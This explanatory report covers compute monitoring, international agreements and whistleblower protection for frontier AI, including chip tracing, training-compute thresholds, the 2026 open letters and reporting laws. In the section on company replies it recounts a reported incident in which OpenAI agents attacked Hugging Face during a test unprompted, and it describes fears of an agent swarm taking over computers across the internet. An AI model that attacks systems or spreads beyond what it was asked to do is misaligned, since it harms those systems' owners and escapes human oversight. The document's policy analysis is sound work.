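# Compute monitoring, international agreements and whistleblower protection: three proposals for governing frontier AI

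## What the three proposals are and why they are made together

Compute monitoring, international agreements and whistleblower protection are three proposals for governing frontier AI, the AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time. Compute is the computing power used to train and run these models, and most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Compute monitoring lets an outside party, usually a government, find out who holds these chips, where they are or what they are being used for, so that outsiders don't have to rely on developers' own accounts of large AI projects. An international agreement would bind states to common rules on frontier AI, so that no state has to hold back alone. Some versions would ban training models beyond a certain size. Whistleblower protection forbids employers to punish workers who report danger or wrongdoing, so that facts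 known only to insiders can come out.

Suppose two rival states have agreed not to train models beyond a certain size, and one suspects the other of doing so in secret. The suspicious state could start with chip records. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reviewed what can currently be learned from them. The research institute Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. That figure would give the suspicious state a rough upper limit on the size of any cluster its rival could be hiding, but would not show where the chips are or whether they are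 being used for training.

Inspectors could visit a data centre that the rival has declared, count the chips, and compare power use and logs with the work the operator reported, but they cannot inspect a site they don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten find that outsiders can detect most facilities with the computing power of 10,000 H100s (the H100 is a widely used AI chip from Nvidia) as long as nobody tries to hide them. They cannot rule out that a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents would go undetected, although they think a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide. Their estimate rests on a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

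An engineer on the secret project could provide the missing evidence by confirming that the run took place and explaining where it happened, who ordered it, and whether the people in charge knew that it broke the promise. One such person might be enough. But the engineer may approve of the project, be frightened, or be lying, and the suspicious state cannot seek testimony from someone it does not know exists.

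### Training, inference and the size of a run

Training is the process in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Inference is the running of the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Engineers give the size of a training run as a total number of FLOP, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The total follows from four quantities, all of which an outsider can at least estimate:

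FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second of each chip × fraction of that peak achieved × running time in seconds

An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. Ten thousand of them running at 40 percent of that rate for 90 days perform roughly 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Eight H100s would take about 300 years to do the same run. A rule on large training runs can therefore leave small users of AI chips alone, and most of the proposals do.

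*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification as the processes and tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports wrongdoing or danger at an organisation. Such a report can be one of the tools of verification.

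### Why compute is a point of control

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms, compute and people who know how to combine them. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the first full case for governing AI through compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper whose nineteen authors included staff of OpenAI and of several universities and research institutes. They argue that frontier models need enormous amounts of compute, and that compute is easier to control than anything else that goes into them. They credit Tim Hwang with having been among the first to point out the importance of compute, in 2018.

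As evidence of the need, they cite the compute used for notable AI systems, which had doubled about every six months and grown by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. Chips improved much more slowly, with performance per dollar doubling every two to two and a half years, so developers sustained the growth largely by buying more chips. A frontier developer therefore had to assemble ever more hardware at ever greater expense, which makes frontier development easier to monitor.

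Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute easier to control. It is detectable because large clusters need a lot of power and space. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, for example, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling and needs a large building, a power connection and permits. Compute is excludable because whoever has the chip can cut off a user's access. It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up their performance. Finally, very few firms make it. Data and algorithms compare badly on most of these counts. Others can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, and the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Talent is hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a state may track or direct researchers.

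Sastry and colleagues expect any regime to include rules on what people do with AI. But they think that regulating only its use and not its construction, as one might by analogy with most products, would come too late for the most severe risks. They argue that a single copy of a finished model may run on a few dozen chips, far too few to find reliably, and that thieves can steal a model whose owner never released it.

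The fourth property, concentration, has held up well since 2024. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), TSMC of Taiwan fabricates the processors and joins them to their memory, a step called advanced packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of advanced fabrication at about 90 percent. It also estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, by value, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor output. Most of the remaining processors go into phones, personal computers and networking equipment. Monitoring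 packaging lines and memory sales would therefore presumably give a better count of AI chips than monitoring silicon wafers.

Ownership of data centres is less concentrated, but still uneven. Weijers, Veld and Baker compiled 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48 percent of them, weighted by investment. If their public data are representative, this gives US law some influence over compute in other countries.

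The chokepoints are not tight, however. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped seven million memory stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new US export controls closed off that market. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. China also has its own advanced chipmaker, SMIC. A concentrated supply chain makes an accurate count possible, but someone still has to check who the customers are, and controls on new sales cannot recover what has already been stockpiled.

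### Three aims of monitoring

People who ask for compute monitoring want it for different purposes, and an arrangement that works well for one may be nearly useless for another.

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China to keep them from a rival. For this purpose, a chip's location matters most. CSIS cites estimates that more than a million Nvidia chips, which the company had made less powerful for export, reached China through grey markets. To counter such diversion, the proposed Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to support location checks. Critics of the bill reply that a chip's location does not show who is using it, since a chip in Singapore could be used by an American university or a Chinese military contractor. A foreign developer can also rent computing power from an American cloud provider without importing any chips.

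A regulator, by contrast, wants compute data to show which companies under its jurisdiction are training very large models, so that it can apply safety rules to them. Sastry and colleagues call this visibility. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump has since revoked, required companies to report large computing clusters and the biggest training runs. Because these companies have legal addresses and a lot to lose, self-reporting with penalties for false statements is largely effective. A compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which duties apply, exempts everyone else from reporting.

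Verifying mutual restraint is much harder. The party being monitored is a state, with intelligence services and perhaps a strong motive to cheat, and it has to show that no forbidden run has taken place anywhere on its territory. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper without formal peer review, divide the problem in two. The verifier must establish that the declared uses of large-scale compute are what the other side claims, and that no undeclared uses exist, whether in the spare capacity of known data centres or in hidden ones. It must do both without exposing the other side's models, data and code, because no government would let inspectors take those away.

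The aims can conflict. Baker and colleagues point out that export bans on whole countries also block harmless uses, and that a reliable way to check how exported chips are used might allow more sales with the same security. CSIS observes that Beijing has used the export controls to justify heavy investment in Chinese chip firms. If those firms succeed, a future treaty body will have more factories to monitor, some of them in the country it most needs to check. However, Scher and Thiergart note that export controls keep compute in fewer countries, so a treaty would need fewer governments to take part. They add that a secure American lead could make a treaty unnecessary for a time, since Washington could then control frontier development through domestic law. It is unclear which effect is larger, and this probably depends on how fast Chinese chipmaking improves.

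### What each proposal lacks without the others

An agreement without evidence of compliance depends on trust, and rival states have little trust in each other. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues compare the position of states to the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of two parties who would both gain from cooperating but don't. Each state might prefer joint restraint to a race, but neither will restrain itself if it expects the other to cheat, because it would then face the same dangers from the other's AI systems and have a weaker industry of its own. Verification changes states' incentives by making cheating likely to be discovered. Harack and colleagues cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which became possible partly because negotiators had new ways to verify missiles.

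Chip data supply some of that evidence but leave large gaps. Epoch AI acknowledges on its website, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who is using it or how much. Heavy use of a data centre doesn't prove that it is training models either, since most AI compute goes to inference.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, argues that if an agreement limits compute alone, progress will continue through better algorithms and data. He cites an investigation which found that researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. No known method could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. But many ideas that work in small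 experiments fail at scale, so researchers who want to advance the frontier still need larger and more visible tests.

Insiders can fill part of this gap because they know what a project is for. Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, whereas the technical methods still need years of development. But they caution that the results depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. An insider also sees only one employer, and often only one team within it, so an engineer at a company that keeps the rules cannot report on a company that breaks them. A single person's word is weak evidence for accusing a government, so chip records and inspections matter as corroboration. If someone reports a hidden cluster, for example, inspectors can look for it. Without an international agreement, an insider may have no violation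 to report and no international body to report it to.

Aaron Scher and colleagues put all three elements into one draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It combines controls on chips with restrictions on research, and its notes list violations that whistleblowers could expose, including undeclared clusters, chips diverted to secret facilities, and prohibited research. The drafters hope that people working on a secret project may themselves fear what they are building. They also acknowledge that a state offering money to foreign whistleblowers may appear to be paying citizens to betray their own country.

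"Whistleblower protection" can refer to a domestic law or a treaty provision, and the two may have little in common in practice. Most of the laws now under discussion would protect an employee who reports an AI company to the authorities in their own country. They would not help an engineer in another state's secret programme, because the engineer's own government is the offender. For that engineer, Scher suggests anonymous channels and guarantees of asylum that extend to the family.

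Chip data and insiders are also not fully independent sources of evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten note that smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces of any kind, so a site too small for satellites to pick out also has fewer possible witnesses. Scher expects AI systems to take over much of AI research within several years, and copies of an AI system are considerably harder to detect than human researchers. A secret project that needs few chips and hardly any staff would be difficult to find through either chip data or insiders.

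## The open letters and papers that asked for them, and the replies

Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and company employees have put these demands to governments in a series of open letters and papers. Most of the calls contained only one or two of the three proposals. Their target has also moved. The signatories of the first letter, in March 2023, wanted to stop the training of more powerful models. The two main calls of 2026 concern AI systems that take over AI research itself, which outsiders would find harder to observe. One is *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from company employees. The other is a paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

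### The calls of 2023 to 2025

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* about a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They also asked regulators to track large pools of computing power. No leading developer paused. A pause would have been hard to check because OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4, so outsiders could not have known which training runs used more.

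In October of that year, scientists from China and Western countries held the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, at Ditchley Park in England, and asked governments to monitor large data centres. At their next meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. In Venice that September, they asked for funding for research into verification. Scientists cannot commit their governments, but these statements had supporters in both China and the West, the rivals that an agreement would have to include.

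Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, and 23 co-authors combined the three proposals in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024. They asked regulators to monitor supercomputer use and protect whistleblowers, and called for national institutions with the power to help bring about international agreements. Two weeks later, in a letter known as "Right to Warn", 13 current and former employees of AI companies asked their employers for the freedom to voice concerns about risk.

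The two calls of autumn 2025 were much shorter and reached a wider public. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, another Future of Life Institute project, proposed prohibiting the development of AI that outperforms humans at essentially all mental tasks until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Its short text probably helped attract signatories as different as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Neither call explained how to check that states were complying.

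| Date | Call | Signatories or authors | Which of the three proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | *Pause Giant AI Experiments* | More than 30,000 people, including Bengio and Elon Musk | Compute monitoring |
| From October 2023 | International Dialogues on AI Safety | Senior scientists from China and the West | Compute monitoring, international agreements |
| May 2024 | *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* | 25 researchers | All three |
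| September 2025 | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | More than 200 public figures and scientists | International agreement |
| October 2025 | *Statement on Superintelligence* | More than 800 people at its launch | None by name; a prohibition |
| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | More than 1,300 AI company employees | International effort to develop tools |
| September 2026 | Chan and colleagues | 22 researchers | Oversight of data centres, international agreements |

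### "Pacing the Frontier"

The employees published their letter on 28 July 2026. The Next Web reported the first day's count in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and by 2 August the software developer Simon Willison had reported 1,324 signatures. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao.

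The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the short letter in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories note that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. If that happens, they warn, progress could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They say society may then need a way to gain time, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow the whole frontier. So they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

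This is a request for preparation, so a person can sign it while believing that nobody should slow down yet, or that the need may never arise. Mowshowitz, who supports the letter and would have gone further, thinks this is why so many people signed. He also praises the choice of "pacing" over "pause" and the decision to leave the worst dangers unnamed. But the letter leaves its mechanisms undefined, as the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, pointed out. It contains nothing on chips, inspections or the protection of employees who warn of danger.

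On the first evening, Andrew Trask compared the number of signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn and found that the letter had been signed by 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of those at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, or about 4 percent across the three. The staff numbers presumably include salespeople and lawyers, and Mowshowitz notes that far more than 4 percent of the best-known researchers signed. He also found xAI, Musk's company, conspicuously absent. The letter is therefore good evidence that many senior researchers are worried, but it doesn't show whether the employees who didn't sign are worried too.

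OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. OpenAI's endorsement was conditional. The company believes that development may eventually accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

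Signatories who want a slowdown may mean something far milder than the pause proposed in 2023. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, said that most of the signatories he knows mean a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes him in reply to critics who had read the letter as a demand to stop. Other campaigners wanted an actual slowdown. Earlier in July, Thomas Larsen and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project had proposed a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. They want the development of superintelligence to take perhaps a decade, instead of the single year they now expect.

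### The paper on automated AI research

Two months after the letter, a paper by Chan and colleagues made the argument that the letter had left out. Stan (2026) covered it on 28 September in *The window for action may close*. Seven of the paper's 22 authors, including Hinton and Bengio, had also co-written the 2024 *Science* paper. Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft joined them in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

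They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They focus on software improvements because a company can put a better model to work on its own research almost at once, whereas new chips and data centres take years. In the loop they describe, AI systems do research that produces better and cheaper AI systems, which gives the company more and better researchers on the same hardware. They estimate that once AI systems match experts at AI research, at running costs comparable to today's, a single frontier developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies now employ.

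Whether the loop accelerates depends on the returns to research effort, which economists call r. Roughly, r is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Each new improvement is usually harder to find than the last. If r is below 1, progress slows even with all research automated. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate. If r is above 1, the automated workforce grows faster than the problems get harder, and progress accelerates for as long as r stays above 1. Chan and colleagues cite work by Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would reach ten times its present rate within about a year and a half of full automation.

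The paper acknowledges that the estimates of r rest on little data and simplified models. It also lists possible obstacles: some tasks may resist automation, a large training run can take three months or more, and data may run short in fields such as biology, where AI systems cannot quickly check their own results.

They consider it an open question whether compute would limit progress, and this may be the most important question for monitoring. If experiments must grow in step with frontier training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot set off an intelligence explosion. A government that could monitor and restrict large clusters would then have considerable control over progress. If small experiments are enough, monitoring compute would reveal little and do little to slow progress. The small-scale innovations that Scher cites suggest that small experiments may be enough,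 although those innovations did not come from a fully automated laboratory.

Another difficulty is that companies use new systems internally before releasing them, which a count of chips would not reveal. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report standard indicators to them and to outside auditors. These could include the share of research contributions that AI systems make, how quickly algorithms become more efficient, and how companies divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labour. Companies could also have to report how they decide to use a new system internally and any incidents it causes.

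They also want governments to consider placing independent auditors inside some of the companies. They base the idea on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors at American nuclear power stations, and the federal office that supervises national banks. Like whistleblowers, these auditors would know what a project is for, but they could report it without risking their careers. They could still miss a project that the company hid from them, and the paper oddly contains no proposal on whistleblowers, who might reveal it.

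The strongest measures on the list would restrain development directly. Governments could limit how much capabilities increase within a given period, or make continued development depend on adequate safeguards. They could plan with data centre operators how to pause particular research workloads in an emergency, and prepare ways to verify an agreement with other states. The paper presents all of these as options to consider. It gives no figure or unit for the limit on capability increases, and it warns that a government could abuse a badly designed rule to slow down every company except a favoured one.

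### Replies from companies and the White House

Dario Amodei, the most prominent signatory of *Pacing the Frontier*, went further within seven weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* dates to Saturday, 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must now slow the rate at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had asked them to. He fears that within six to twelve months, a similar but more capable swarm could take over computers across the entire internet.

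His plan has three steps. Each frontier company would first give a team of outside evaluators the same access as its employees, to verify its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

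Amodei also explained why he now favours a slowdown, an idea that made little sense to him in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study during a pause. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do show the dangerous behaviour, and he thinks one or two extra years of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. This is a fair point about research on the models, but it does not apply to the institutions he now wants, such as trained auditors and methods of verification, which governments could have started to build in 2023.

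Altman agreed that the industry needs to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would adopt embedded evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not address the danger that worries Amodei most, because the Hugging Face attack came from systems that OpenAI had not released.

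Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied on 15 September that the industry did not need to slow down together, citing Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His example shows that a company can hold back a product by itself, but the employees' letter, which his own chief scientist had signed, is about whether a company can keep doing so while its rivals continue.

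President Trump rejected the idea of guardrails, writing that the only one AI needs is a strong and smart president, Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). Yet on 29 September, the day he also vowed never to "stifle" AI, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies accepted internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

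In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the accord encouraged steps similar to his embedded evaluators, with whom Anthropic had by then begun to work. He also wants a law that requires risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, sets speed limits to prevent AI systems from taking over all AI research, and governs the pace of the frontier more generally. This goes well beyond the accord, because an auditor invited by a company can tell the public that something is wrong, but only a law can force the company to stop.

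### The Institute for Progress critique

The most careful criticism of the employees' letter came from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that generally wants faster innovation. Its researchers divided the letter into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be seriously risky, and that building the option to pace development is a good response. They found empirical support for the first, although it remains uncertain, and judged that the other two rest more on qualitative argument.

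They first question whether AI progress is accelerating. AI systems are clearly taking over more research tasks, but progress may not speed up, because each further advance may also be harder to make. Even full automation might only keep progress at its current rate. According to Anthropic's own measurements, its Mythos models have started a steeper trend in capabilities, but Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. This disagreement between two respectable measurements would also be a problem for anyone enforcing a speed limit, who would need to know whether the speed had changed.

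The second doubt is that a slowdown could delay new cures and other benefits of better AI. Fist and Khan, who led the work, raise this point but do not conclude that a slowdown would be a mistake. Summarizing the recommendations in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they and their colleagues write that they "aren't certain whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides", and they worry in particular that governments would regulate badly.

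But the same worry leads them to favour preparation. They argue that if automated research causes a visible disaster, the public will demand action, and politicians with no plan may adopt a crude measure such as the recently proposed ban on AI data centres. That ban would delay medical and commercial uses of AI as well as the dangerous research. They would rather decide in advance which research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and at what threshold. If a company crossed the threshold, the government would give it incentives to move staff and compute to safety research or to spreading existing AI. Progress under such a rule might still be much faster than it is today, which is close to what Ball said the signatories want.

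The Institute applies five tests to any measure taken now. The measure should target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and avoid slowing the spread of existing AI. It should have few downsides, or bring other benefits, if the risks turn out to be small. It should not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage or create a regulator that others could easily misuse. The 23 recommendations that pass include a law to protect whistleblowers, monitoring of compute by intelligence agencies, oversight of chip sales, research into verification, and talks with China on guidelines and ways to verify them. The Institute is unsure about slowing down, but it asks for all three proposals in more detail than the employees who want the option to slow down.

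The Institute for Progress also wants to tighten export controls and extend the American lead over China, to give Washington more time and a stronger negotiating position. This fits badly with the rest of the package. A lead provides more time only if the United States is willing to give up some of it by slowing down. If American companies use it to move further ahead, China has less reason to believe an offer of joint restraint. Amodei faces the same difficulty, because he wants the United States to coordinate with Beijing on safety and to keep the export controls.

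### The motives of the signatories

Many readers will ask why people who think AI is so dangerous keep building it, a criticism with a long history. Musk signed the 2023 letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* cites financial evidence that Anthropic had filed confidential draft papers for a possible stock market listing while Amodei was calling for a slower pace, and that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its work.

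The signatories answer that companies face the same prisoner's dilemma as states. If Anthropic stopped, its rivals would carry on and the world would have one fewer careful developer. Wanting a rule that binds everyone is consistent with declining to follow it alone. Amodei adds that a leading company that takes precautions pushes others to copy them, because good engineers prefer to work there. He says that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that it would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

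The first part of this answer is sound but limited, and the second is harder to test. Amodei concedes that being in the lead makes a company's good example more powerful but also accelerates the whole field. Without some measure of both effects, the argument could justify staying in the lead under almost any circumstances. A better test is whether companies take steps that do not depend on their rivals, such as bringing in embedded evaluators, which both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised. The value of that promise will depend on whether the evaluators can publish what they find and whether the company can dismiss them.

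The other common objection is that rules on frontier AI would protect established companies. OpenAI's part in wording the letter feeds this suspicion, as does Amodei's promise that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, so his second step would also need legal help. The same summer, Anthropic did not sign an open letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison notes that it instead called for a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. Anthropic also denied ever asking for a ban on open weights.

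Whether incumbents would gain depends on how the rule is written. If every company may improve its models by the same amount each year, the leader keeps its lead. If the limit applies only above a high level of capability, smaller companies can catch up while the leaders wait. Chan and colleagues propose the stricter reporting and auditing only for companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research or above a set threshold, which puts the burden on the incumbents. The Institute's fifth test is meant to exclude rules that concentrate power in a few companies. A law that the largest companies helped to draft might not keep either safeguard, and legislators would do well to check which companies each provision would burden.

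Self-interest also cannot explain all of the support. The September paper has 22 authors, and only four list a post at OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft. Most of the others work at universities and research institutes that have no obvious stake in protecting those companies from competition.

Worry about automated research is common among AI researchers more widely. Lermen (2026) cites a study by Field and colleagues, who interviewed 25 leading researchers from industry and academia. Twenty of the researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks of AI. But 25 interviews are too few to establish what the whole field believes, and a researcher can consider the risk serious without wanting a slowdown.

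*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a much larger survey, did ask about speed. Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed affected all projects equally. That condition is useful because it removes the fear of falling behind a rival. About 35 percent chose a slower rate, 27 percent the current rate, and 38 percent a faster one. The researchers answered in late 2023, when AI systems did very little AI research, and "slower" meant slower than the pace at that time, which the field has since exceeded.

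## Reporting large training runs and large customers of computing power

Governments have made the most progress on the simplest kind of compute monitoring, in which developers declare what they are building and cloud providers identify their largest customers. This doesn't require inspecting chips. The main laws use a compute threshold to determine which developers they cover, so coverage depends heavily on how a company calculates its own compute use.

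### Two ways to estimate training compute

One method starts from the model. A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations while the training software works out the correction. This gives the usual approximation:

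C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 4 × 10^11 parameters and 4 × 10^13 training tokens therefore needs about 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The other method starts from the hardware. A cluster of 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, performs about 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP in 60 days if the chips run at 40 percent of that peak (their utilisation).

Both figures could easily describe the same run. Under a law with a threshold of 10^26 operations, the developer would be exempt by the first figure but not by the second, although they differ by only 8 percent. If the chips ran at 38 percent of their peak instead of 40, the second figure would also fall below the threshold. California's law prescribes no method. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 accept either method if the developer believes its estimate is accurate to within 30 percent.

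Outsiders can make much larger errors. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active at a time, and that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the active parameters, well below the European threshold of 10^25. Someone who used the total would get 6 × 10^25, well above it. The lower figure is plausible given the chip time DeepSeek reported. In about 2.8 million chip-hours, its chips could have performed roughly 10^25 operations at 10^15 a second, so the lower figure implies a utilisation of about a third. The comparison is rough because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at a lower precision, at which the chips run faster.

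### What developers have to report

In 2023 Executive Order 14110 set the first American threshold for reporting training runs, at 10^26 operations, with a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also covered any computing cluster in a single data centre with a peak speed above 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make this reporting quarterly. Companies would have declared any large runs and clusters under way or planned for the next six months, then had 30 days to answer questions about security, safety tests and ownership of the finished model. The department expected the rule to cover no more than about 15 companies.

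The order was revoked in January 2025, and no final rule followed. Under the proposal, the government would have received notice of a large training run before it began. Neither California nor New York has replaced this advance notice.

The EU AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. Above that, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk large enough to affect the whole European market or society. The total includes fine-tuning and the compute used to generate synthetic training data. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as test results and the number of users. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents.

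| Rule | Training compute | What the developer reports, and when | Maximum penalty | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 and proposed rule of 2024 | 10^26 | Current and planned runs and clusters, to the Commerce Department every quarter | $10,000 or a year in prison | Order revoked, rule never final |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | That a model has reached or will reach the threshold, to the European Commission within two weeks; serious incidents without undue delay | 3 percent of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
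| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Critical safety incidents, to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; risks from internal use every quarter | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Safety incidents, to an office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

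In California, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The same law protects whistleblowers. New York's law is similar. Illinois has gone further and will require annual independent audits from 2028.

The state laws use compute only to determine which developers are covered. California does not require developers to report how much compute they used. A company that estimates that its training run used 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP can conclude that the law does not apply and file nothing, which leaves the state with no figure to check. The largest companies have little reason to try to avoid the law this way, because they are known to train frontier models. The gap matters more for a newcomer or a developer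 that wants to keep its training secret.

### Customer checks by cloud providers

A developer that rents its chips leaves records with the cloud provider that owns them. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Lennart Heim and colleagues (2024) proposed using those records much as regulators use the records of banks, which must identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. They described four roles for a cloud provider: securing its customers' models and data, keeping records, verifying what customers tell the government, and in some cases enforcing the rules by withdrawing service.

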